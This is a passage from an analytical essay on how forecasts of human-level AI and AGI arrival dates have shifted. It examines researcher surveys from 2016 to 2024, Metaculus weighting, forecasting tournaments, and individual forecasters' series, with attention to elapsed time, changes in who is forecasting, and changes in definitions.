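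After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts again. Using their revised date of 2060 for 2022, they wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier since 2016. Much the same team thus reported that the forecast had shortened by eight years, measured in years remaining, and by one year, measured by calendar date. The revised figures for the two surveys also include a forecast whose date moved later even though fewer years remained until it.

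| Forecast | Years remaining, 2016 | Years remaining, 2022 | Fall | Due to elapsed time | Due to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 45 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 122 | 142 | −20 | 6 | −26 |

Elapsed time accounts for a smaller share of the change in years remaining when the forecast date moves a long way. Between 2022 and 2023, the years remaining until HLMI fell by 14, because the forecast date moved 13 years earlier and one year passed.

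Figures in a summary are hard to compare when some are calendar dates and others are years remaining. Sarma and colleagues report the change in HLMI forecasts as a 13-year move in the date, but say that timelines based on Metaculus' criteria shifted from 50 years to five. If the 50-year figure dates from 2020 and the five-year figure from 2025, the forecast date moved 40 years, from 2070 to 2030, and the other five years of the 45-year drop are elapsed time.

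### What a forecast should do when nothing happens

As time passes, a consistent forecaster should usually move her date later even if she learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived. She removes the probability she had given to the years that have passed and scales up the rest to 100%. If F(t) was her old probability of AGI by time t, and it is now time s, her new probability is

F_new(t) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

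Her new median is the year when her old curve reaches the point halfway between F(s) and 100%. How far her median moves depends on the shape of the curve. The four forecasters below all had a median of 2050 at the start of 2020, and over the next six years they learned nothing about AI except that AGI hadn't arrived.

| Belief at the start of 2020 | Median in 2020 | Median in 2026 | Years remaining in 2026 |
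|---|---|---|---|
| No chance before 2030, then spread evenly until 2070 | 2050 | 2050 | 24 |
| Spread evenly over the 60 years until 2080 | 2050 | 2053 | 27 |
| A constant 2.3% chance in each year that AGI has not yet arrived | 2050 | 2056 | 30 |
| A constant but unknown yearly chance, estimated at 3.2% for the first year | 2050 | 2062 | 36 |

The first forecaster had ruled out early arrival, so six years without AGI give her no reason to change her forecast. The second had put 10% of her probability on those years. She now spreads her probability evenly over the remaining 54 years, so her median is 27 years away. The third thinks that if AGI hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. Her median therefore stays 30 years away, and its calendar date moves a year later every year even though she has not changed her mind about anything.

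The fourth forecaster's date slips even faster because she also learns from the failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Tom Davidson's model of this kind. In one example, someone who starts with a 1 in 100 chance of AGI in the next year lowers it to 1 in 200 after a hundred years of failure, while someone with a firmer starting belief lowers it only to 1 in 110. The last row of the table uses the faster of these two rules, so the median date slips two years for every uneventful year.

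An unchanged date is therefore a sign of some shortening, unless the forecaster had given no probability to the years that passed. If the third forecaster still says 2050 in 2026, she must now think AGI is more likely in any given year than she used to.

This gives a third way to read the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2016 curve reached 10% in 2025, so if it rose steadily until then, it had reached about 7% by the 2022 survey. Six years without news should have moved the 50% date to the point where the old curve reached about 53%, which is around 2064 on a straight line through its 10% and 50% dates. The 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2060, roughly four years earlier. This shortening is between the two published descriptions in size.

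By the same calculation, six years without news would have moved the 10% date from 2025 to about 2030, and the survey gave 2029. The shift therefore need not reflect growing doubt about early arrival. The date for full automation moved 26 years later, while even the fourth forecaster's rule would have moved it only 12. Fewer than a hundred people answered that question in 2016, so some of this difference may be chance.

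These estimates are rough because they treat the average curve as one person's forecast. The respondents also differed between the surveys, and they had learned a great deal about AI in those six years. The no-news date is only a better baseline than the old date for measuring how what they learned changed their forecasts.

### Always twenty years away

If forecasts always put human-level AI 20 years away, as in the old joke, the years remaining would stay constant and the forecast date would move one year later every year.

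Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on 257 public predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates were between 16 and 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, and in 13 of the 33 that it attributes to non-experts. One suggested explanation is that a date at this distance makes the predictor's work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. The paper found no support for a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

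Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts weak evidence of a preference for that range. They find the comparison with 15 predictions that had already failed more worrying. The failed predictions were for dates about as far ahead as the rest, which suggests that newer predictions might contain the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later found that the split between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. The share of predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 27%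 for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He thought the tendency held in every group except the last, though he described the data as "incredibly sparse".

The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies it as selection bias, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: three for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though people made the same three predictions each time. If failed predictions look just like all predictions, as they did in Armstrong and Sotala's data, then the newer predictions must have been shorter than the older ones.

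A more direct test compares each prediction's distance with the year it was made. If everyone had always predicted the same date, the distance would shrink by a year each year, and the correlation would be strongly negative. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of 0.13 for the 65 entries left after removing duplicates, survey results and some other items. That is roughly what a moving horizon would produce. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about the long run. The six made before 1980 all had distances below the collection's median of 30 years.

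Sound reasoning can also produce a moving horizon, where the predicted date recedes and the number of years remaining stays the same. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed, and the forecaster with a constant yearly chance is an example. Her estimate of the years remaining should stay the same as long as she learns nothing about how hard AGI is. An estimate that stays the same despite important news is suspicious.

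Surveys may encourage such habits. The fixed-probabilities version of the researchers' survey asks for a number of years, so someone who thinks of AGI as "about 20 years off" can repeat that answer every time without noticing that her date has moved later. Some respondents in 2023 evidently thought in dates instead, because they entered a calendar year, and the team had to subtract 2023 from their answers.

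Whatever causes it, a moving horizon can't explain the recent change in forecasts. It makes dates later, and they have become earlier.

### The line that reached the present

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, March 2023) reported that the strong question's forecast date was about ten years away. A chart in the post's discussion shows the question's forecast dates over time, with a straight line fitted to them. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier each year, so the years remaining fell by 6.5 per year. If extended, the line would meet the present date at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. The person who shared the chart gave this as the date of AGI if forecasters kept updating at the same rate.

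At the end of that October, the strong question's median was June 2033, more than seven years away. The median date had been close to that in March 2023, so almost all of the fall in years remaining since then came from the passage of time.

The original line fit the forecasts poorly. Working back from the crossing point gives a date of about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual forecast was about 2033. One reader saw in the chart that forecast dates drifted later during 2021 and then dropped steeply, so a single straight line averaged the two movements. When someone fitted a new line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the predicted arrival moved forward by almost two years.

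| Data used for the line | Fall in the date, per year | Fall in years remaining, per year | Where the line meets the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| First download | 6.5 years | 7.5 years | June 2025 |
| Second download | 5.5 years | 6.5 years | October 2025 |
| Forecasts since the start of 2022 | 16 years | 17 years | October 2023 |

The last line fits the recent data better because it passes close to the actual forecast for March 2023, but it also implied that AGI was seven months away.

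Better data would not have fixed the method, because almost any line of this kind eventually reaches a point where the forecast date is the current date. A forecast that stays at 2033 reaches it in 2033, and one that keeps moving earlier reaches it sooner. Beyond that point, the falling line gives a past date for an event that hasn't happened, which is impossible. Before that, either the fall has to slow down or AGI has to arrive, and the slope doesn't show which.

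The extrapolation also assumes that forecasters will make revisions they could already have made. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030. She thinks there is a one in three chance that research will go well over the next year, in which case she would raise her forecast to 50%. Otherwise, she would lower it to 20%. Her expected forecast for next year is then 30%, the same as today's. If she were certain she would reach 50%, she would already have reason to say 50%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post that charts repeated forecasts by the same individuals, states the principle that people who update correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Median dates are a slight exception because they tend to move later in uneventful years, but the trend in the chart is in the opposite direction.

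Real forecasters can be slow to react, and a community forecast includes old predictions that nobody has revisited. A forecast date might therefore keep moving earlier for a while after the news that first shifted it, and in early 2023 it was reasonable to suspect that the Metaculus date would do so. But this kind of lag lasts only until people catch up. The individuals in the 2026 post mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and all of those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Extrapolating from the first of these movements would have missed both reversals. The directions are more trustworthy than the distances, because the post used a loose standard for which definitions of AGI counted as similar and rounded the forecasts to four points in time.

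### Equal years and equal proportions

Fitting a straight line also treats a five-year drop as equivalent whether 50 years remain or six. An alternative is to assume that the years remaining shrink by a constant proportion. If a forecast starts at 16 years in 2023 and loses a quarter of its remaining time each year, it falls to 12, 9 and 6.75 years, and the forecast date moves from 2039 to 2036, 2034 and late 2032. The date moves by less each year, and the years remaining approach zero without reaching it. Over a short period, noisy data could fit either pattern.

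The proportional change in the time remaining until AGI is often a better guide to how much a forecaster's view has changed than the difference in years. Suppose one forecaster's median drops from 60 years away to 50, and another's drops from 12 to 4. The first change is larger in years, but if each forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, the first has raised that chance from 1.1% to 1.4%, and the second from 5.6% to 15.9%.

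On a chart with a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal numbers of years. If the chart starts at 80 years remaining, a drop from 80 to 40 takes up half the height and a drop from 8 to 4 is barely visible. The two drops look the same size on a logarithmic axis, because equal distances there stand for equal ratios.

However, proportions exaggerate the effect of elapsed time. A forecaster who always says 2035 has 15 years remaining in 2020, 10 in 2025, 5 in 2030 and 1 in 2034. On a logarithmic axis, her line falls more and more steeply even though her date never changes. Measuring the proportional change against the no-news date is safer. Between 2016 and 2022, the years remaining for HLMI fell 16%, from 45 to 38. The fall is about 10% when measured against the 42 years that would have remained without news.

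Metaculus appears to use a different kind of logarithmic axis. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the weak question's listing, the labels on the date axis include 2030, 2036 and 2042, and later 2096, 2141 and 2200. If the labels are evenly spaced, the 12 years after 2030 take up as much room as the 104 years after 2096. The scale seems to count from 2020, when the question opened, rather than from the day someone views it. A move from 2060 to 2050 would therefore cover the same distance on the axis in 2026 as in 2020, even though it would remove almost a third of the remaining time in 2026, compared with a quarter in 2020.

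## Changes in who is forecasting

The people behind a forecast can change even when the question, the statistic and the treatment of time stay the same. This happens constantly on Metaculus, which weights recent forecasts so heavily that a few dozen active users can move a date that many hundreds have contributed to.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. The forecast with rank n gets a weight proportional to

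e^√n.

By default, forecasts from bots don't count.

These weights rise steeply. If 300 people have forecast on a question, the newest forecast counts about 160 times as much as the one ranked 150th, and the 22 newest have about as much weight as the other 278 combined.

| People with a forecast on the question | Newest forecasts that hold half the weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12 |
| 300 | 22 |
| 1,800 | 57 |

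Metaculus' rule of thumb is that a question with N forecasters needs about √N new or updated forecasts to change its prediction substantially. That is 17 forecasts for a question with 300 forecasters, or 42 for the strong question, which has roughly 1,800. If all 1,800 forecasts still stand, the newest 3% hold half the weight and the newest 200 hold more than 90%, so the displayed date mostly reflects the views of people who made or updated a forecast recently.

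The weighting keeps the date current, since people who forecast in 2020 and never came back have almost no influence. But it also makes the date sensitive to who is active. Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" a forecast, which resubmits the same numbers with a new timestamp. If 22 people who had forecast early dates reaffirmed them in the same week on a question with 300 forecasters, they would have half the weight, and the community date could fall by years even though nobody had joined, left or changed their mind.

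Metaculus also withdraws a forecast if the user hasn't updated or reaffirmed it for 10% of the question's lifetime, unless they have changed that setting. For the strong question, that period was about 18 years when the question was due to close in 2199, but it would be about six years if the question now closes around the start of 2080. Forecasts from August 2020 would then have begun to lapse in mid-2026, assuming the rule covers forecasts that old. This should have little effect on the median, because those forecasts already had almost no weight.

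### The influx of April 2022

*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Leong was probably describing the weak question, because it fits his description of an AGI becoming "publicly known". He expected that a set of recent AI papers had caused the change.

One commenter noticed that about 60 new people had forecast on the question within a few days, an increase of roughly 20%, and suspected that the papers and the alarm about them on the forum LessWrong had brought it a lot of attention. The newcomers might have thought carefully about the research or followed the crowd. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, found that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. He asked how much of the fall came from existing forecasters moving their dates earlier and how much from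 new forecasters who already expected AGI sooner.

The newcomers alone could have had a large effect. Suppose 60 people join a group of 300, and all of them give dates earlier than the group's 40th percentile. If everyone counts equally, the new median is the 180th of 360 forecasts. The first 180 now consist of the 60 newcomers' forecasts and the earliest 120 from the original group, so the median moves to the old 40th percentile even though nobody has changed their mind.

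How many years that represents depends on how far apart the original dates were. In the following example, the original 300 dates are spread evenly from 2027 to 2057, and the 60 new ones from 2027 to 2039.

| Situation | Median |
|---|---|
| Before anyone joins | 2042 |
| 60 people join and everyone counts equally | 2039 |
| 60 people join and Metaculus' weights apply | 2034 |
| The same, but 60 of the original group also return and reaffirm their dates | 2036 |

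With Metaculus' weights, the newcomers have 83% of the weight because they are the 60 most recent forecasters, and the median falls by more than eight years instead of three. If some of the original group come back within the same few days, they regain much of their influence, and the median falls by about six years. The example treats each forecast as a single date, while real users submit whole distributions, which would smooth out some of the movement.

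The dates in the example are invented, so ending at 2036 shows only that newcomers could have caused the whole fall. Some people did change their minds around then. Lifland's median fell by about ten years between 2021 and July 2022, and he said he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo, who already expected AGI around 2029, had no comparable change that spring.

### Telling newcomers from people who changed their minds

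Metaculus could answer Halperin's question with a list of every forecast on the weak question, its time, and an anonymous code for the person who made it. An analyst could then take group A, everyone with a forecast on 1 April, and group B, everyone with one on 30 April. If M(A, 30 April) is the median of group A's dates at the end of the month, with everyone counted equally, then

M(B, 30 April) − M(A, 1 April) = [M(A, 30 April) − M(A, 1 April)] + [M(B, 30 April) − M(A, 30 April)].

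The change within group A comes from people revising their forecasts. The difference between the two groups on 30 April comes from people joining. If the analyst keeps the last forecasts of anyone in group A who withdrew, it also comes from people leaving. Repeating the calculation with Metaculus' weights would show how much the weighting added.

Nobody appears to have published this breakdown for either AGI question. Outside analysts usually have only the combined forecast and the number of forecasters. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, a post about Metaculus, described a test that one could run "if one had access to the individual predictions". Records of individual predictions evidently exist, though, because *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* uses Metaculus data to compare the community prediction with a few accomplished users'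 forecasts. That comparison covers yes-or-no questions, not AGI dates.

Even a full list would not show whether newcomers had changed their minds before joining. Someone who joined in April 2022 with a forecast of 2035 might have held that view for years, or might have expected 2050 until she read the new papers. She would count as a newcomer in both cases, although in the second her forecast reflects a real change of opinion. To distinguish the two, Metaculus would have to ask new forecasters what they would have said a year earlier, and they might not remember accurately.

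Halperin pointed out that both explanations are informative, and would be equally informative in a market with real money, where a newcomer can move the price only by betting against people who disagree. Newcomers to Metaculus can move the date without risking money, so he worried that the fall could be "just" a change in who was forecasting.

### Different groups at the same time

Comparing groups that answered similar questions at about the same time gives a rough idea of how much the choice of forecasters matters. The best comparison for 2022 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts over four months, ending on 31 October. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the results with the Metaculus dates from that day.

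The tournament's question about "advanced AI" combined parts of both Metaculus questions. It was roughly the strong question with the Montezuma's Revenge task in place of the model car task.

| Group | Event | When they forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weak question | 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Strong question | 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | Advanced AI | By 31 October 2022 | 2046 |
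| Tournament superforecasters | Advanced AI | By 31 October 2022 | 2060 |

Hadshar judges the tournament's criteria to be harder to meet than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's. If that is right, Metaculus users would have expected the tournament's event between 2028 and 2040, at least 20 years earlier than the superforecasters did and at least six years earlier than the experts did.

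A gap of this size between groups can easily be mistaken for a change over time. The strong question's date in February 2026 was 2033, 27 years earlier than the superforecasters' 2060. But 20 of those years already separated the two groups in October 2022, when the strong question's date was 2040.

Part of the gap may come from how the groups worked. Tournament forecasters discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while that of the AI experts grew by 35%. Metaculus users can comment on one another's forecasts but don't have to. The tournament groups were also small. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts, only nine of whom specialised in AI, answered the question.

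The superforecasters' date was not very stable either. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as much. This definition was more demanding than the one for advanced AI, and the group was more than twice as large. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent.

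Forecasting skill alone doesn't seem to explain the superforecasters' late dates. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict the date that a selected group of forecasters would later give for AGI, and it resolved at June 2030. The selected group therefore expected AGI about 30 years before the tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI. Some of this gap may exist because the two groups were forecasting different events. The selected group was probably forecasting the weak question, since the 2020 question opened a month before the strong question existed. In October, Metaculus users' dates for the weak and strong questions were 12 years apart. Subtracting all 12 years still leaves a gap of about 18 years between the two groups of skilled forecasters.

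Before the question closed in April 2022, 81 other Metaculus users tried to predict the top forecasters' date. Their median prediction was May 2035, nearly five years too late.

Superforecasters had given later dates than experts, but by 2026 the order had reversed, so an analyst can't apply one fixed correction for the difference. In the spring of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. LEAP's superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, so "expert" doesn't describe the same population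 in both.

The LEAP comparison is the cleaner measurement because all three groups answered the same question in the same few weeks. Superforecasters and the public differed by nine years in their forecasts of an event that most of them expected within about a decade.

### Returning to the same people

A survey team can avoid this problem by asking the same people twice. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. It received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These 49 are the returning respondents whose 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

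| Group | Date in 2016 | Date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered in 2016 | 2058 | |
| The 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 |
| New respondents, with an easier definition | | 2060 |

The 49 returning respondents had already given slightly later dates than the full group in 2016. Comparing everyone's 2016 answers with the returning group's 2019 answers would have shown the date moving 18 years later instead of 14, and the extra four years would have come entirely from the change in who replied.

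People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates made up 14% of the returning group and 29% of those who didn't reply. This difference matters because researchers educated in Asia gave much earlier dates in 2016. However, when the team examined all the personal characteristics together, none clearly predicted who would reply.

Matching removes the effect of dropouts on the starting date, but it can't show how the missing people's views changed. The team's tests confirmed that the 14-year move, based on only 49 people, could be chance. Some of it could also come from time passing, since someone who assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI would have moved her date about three years later between the surveys without learning anything new. The result doesn't support the idea that by 2019 these researchers expected HLMI sooner than before, but it is too weak to establish that they expected it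 later.

The returning respondents also illustrate a disadvantage of fixed panels. They had published at leading conferences in 2015, whereas the new respondents had published in 2018. If young researchers who forecast earlier dates keep entering the field, the field's average date will become earlier even if no individual revises their forecast. A fixed panel would miss that change, which a fresh sample would detect. The panel is better for measuring whether people have changed their minds, but it gradually becomes less representative of what current researchers expect.

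LEAP has kept far more of its members. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 335 people, of whom 277 were experts and 58 were superforecasters. The 264 people who answered both the first and eighth waves equal 79% of that total, while the 2019 team could match 14% of the 2016 respondents. The first wave may have been a slightly different size, so the true dropout rate could be a little higher or lower than 21%.

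The repeated LEAP question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level.

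| Matched group | First wave, summer 2025 | Eighth wave, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the matched participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. The small increase in the average therefore includes larger moves in both directions that partly offset each other. Experts also agreed more on which level was most likely, with the share choosing "technology of the century" growing from 38% to 53%.

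Dropouts are unlikely to have reversed this result. If one in five experts left the panel, the average among those who left would need to have fallen by 0.8 levels to cancel the rise of 0.2 among those who stayed. For superforecasters, it would need to have fallen by almost 1.6 levels. Changes that large were uncommon among the people who answered.

LEAP is therefore good evidence that, over nine months, a stable group of people came to expect larger effects from AI. It doesn't show how many years their AGI dates moved, because the institute first asked for those dates in the eighth wave. Someone could expect AI to matter more by 2040 because she now expects AGI sooner, or because she now expects more from less capable systems. If the institute asks the same people the AGI question again, their new answers can be compared directly with those from the eighth wave.

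### A small group that moved a long way

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions, published AGI forecasts from eight of its members in January 2023. Their average 50% date was 2041. In its previous forecast, in 2022, the group had given AGI only a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Its probability of AGI by 2100 rose from 73% to 81% between the two forecasts.

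Samotsvety described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", but the difference is large when expressed in years. The group's probability of AGI by 2042 had risen from 32% to about 50%. It published no 50% date in 2022, but a straight line between the two probabilities it did publish gives about 2068, and assuming a constant yearly chance after 2042 gives about 2062. Depending on the assumption, the 50% date moved 21 to 27 years earlier within a year.

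A change of membership probably can't explain the 18-point increase. Samotsvety says that nearly the same people took part both times. If the earlier figure was also an average of about eight answers, replacing one person could have raised it by at most 12.5 percentage points, and only if that person had answered 0% and the replacement answered 100%. Producing the whole increase this way would have required at least two replacements.

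Smaller changes in such a group are harder to interpret. One of the eight forecasters gave 2060 as their 50% date. If that person had missed the meeting, the mean would have been 2039 instead of 2041, though the median would have moved only from 2038 to 2037.

The definition may have changed a little between the two forecasts. In January the group used an adversarial Turing test in which the AI competes with a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts, and told members to follow the spirit of the definition instead of its exact wording. The group says only that it had previously estimated a "similar" probability. Members attributed the shift to having spent more time on the topic, having used the latest AI systems, and relying less on general arguments from the historical record. They also warned that members who found AI important might have been more likely to join the discussion.

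### Kokotajlo and Lifland, year by year

Changes in who is forecasting don't affect a series of one person's forecasts. The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI dates from as far back as 2018 and 2021, respectively. The table adds their medians as of April 2026, which are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues say in the text only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

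| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
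| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men work on the same project, but their dates have moved differently. Kokotajlo's moved decades earlier before the end of 2020 and has since stayed within a range of about four years. The date he gave in April 2026 is only about a year earlier than the one he gave in November 2020. Lifland's date moved 28 years earlier between 2021 and December 2024. An average of the two would show a steady decline that matches neither man's forecasts.

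During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 in a year, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 in seven months. The passage of time alone does not explain moves this large. In early 2026 both forecasters reversed part of the change. Kokotajlo's date therefore moved about two years later between January 2025 and April 2026, but a year and a half earlier if measured from January 2026.

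The event they were forecasting changed several times. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure comes from a question about machines matching human intelligence, and his early 2020 figure is for HLMI. His November 2020 date is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The apparent 20-year fall during 2020 therefore compares a date the project inferred for HLMI with a date he stated for the point of no return. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as the year by which AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The project has since settled on AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

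Lifland's 2021 and 2022 dates are for transformative AI, which usually means AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In 2020 he had given 2041 for Metaculus' weak question. Starting his series with that date would make it look as though he added 19 years to his forecast in 2021, when he had only answered a harder question. The project lists the 2041 figure but sensibly treats his AGI median for that period as unknown.

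The latest change of definition came in August 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's dates had become slightly earlier since April, and that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The team admits that it had not thought much about this before, and that some members were already making this assumption even though its published notes implied the opposite.

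Assuming that nobody intervenes to delay AGI can move a forecast date earlier even if nobody's view of the technology changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance that governments delay it beyond then. Her overall probability for 2032 is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. Once she assumes that nobody intervenes, she reports 60%, and her median moves from after 2032 to before it. Kokotajlo and Lifland may already have been leaving out such delays, so it is unclear how much the new rule affected their dates. Brendan Halstead also joined the team as a third forecaster in August, so a team average would no longer represent the same people. The later forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher can't extend the table because they are for yet another milestone.

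Small changes in one person's forecasts over time may also be noise. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues compared his medians with theirs, then corrected himself after checking his numbers and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Someone like this could give dates a year apart in the same week without learning anything about AI.

These series are also not independent of one another. When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Lifland also took part in Samotsvety's discussions of AGI, so his shift toward earlier dates may appear in the group's average as well as in his own series. In 2021, Lifland gave later dates partly because he thought people who work on AI and AI safety tend to be those who already expect AGI soon. He attributes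 his mid-2024 move to 2035 partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

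## The same survey questions asked again, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, producing the longest record of their answers to the same forecasting questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the questions as almost identical each time, apart from new ones and small edits that kept some task descriptions accurate. In each round, the team wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues the year before.

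| Survey | Fieldwork | Venues | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

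(JMLR is a journal and the others are conferences. For FAOL in 2016, Grace and colleagues give 2138 in one place and 2136 in another.)

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from Portfolio's report of those results. The forecasts were 21 months old when published, so the series can't show whether researchers changed their minds in 2025 or 2026.

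### Six flat years and a sudden fall

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI is reported as both 2059 and 2060, although both come from the same answers. AI Impacts first calculated that HLMI was 36.6 years away, which gives 2058.6 and rounds to 2059. The team later changed its code and data cleaning, and an increase of 0.9 years would be enough for the date to round to 2060. Portfolio still gives 2059, so the forecast moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the source.

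Some data-cleaning decisions make little difference, such as how to treat an answer of "never". In 2022 the team replaced it with the longest time any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Either way, the curve for a respondent who answered "never" stays near zero for this century, so the average curve hardly changes.

| Between surveys | Time between them | HLMI date moved earlier by | Per year |
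|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 6 years | 1 or 2 years | 0.2 to 0.3 years |
| 2022 and 2023 | 14 months | 12 or 13 years | 10 to 11 years |
| 2023 and 2024 | 14 months | 5 years | 4 years |

About two-thirds of the shift therefore happened in one 14-month gap between surveys. Portfolio summarizes the series as a drop from 45 years away to 18 over eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time. The other 19 average 2.4 years of shift per calendar year, which doesn't match the rate in any of the three intervals.

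Forecasts may have changed during the flat stretch without being recorded, because nobody asked a new sample the HLMI question between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The small group of returning respondents in the 2019 survey gave later dates than before, though possibly by chance. If researchers in general had also moved to later dates by then, their forecasts must have become earlier again before the 2022 survey.

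Chance is a poor explanation for the drop between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds with Yuen's test, which discards the largest and smallest answers before comparing averages, so extreme answers such as a million years have less effect on the result. If researchers' views had been the same in both rounds, differences as large as those observed would turn up about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI and about once in 200 for FAOL. The test included only respondents who named years, not those who gave probabilities. It also can't show whether researchers changed their minds or a different mix of researchers replied.

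### Which date to follow

AI Impacts described the change between 2022 and 2023 as a drop of one to five decades. The range is wide because it covers both the HLMI date, which fell by 13 years, and the FAOL date, which fell by 48. Over the next 14 months, they fell by another 5 and 18 years, respectively. Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for occupations by almost four times as many years as their forecasts for tasks.

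The two changes are nearly equal in proportion. In each cell below, the first number is how many years would have remained at the later survey if the forecast date had not changed, and the second is how many did remain.

| Between surveys | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
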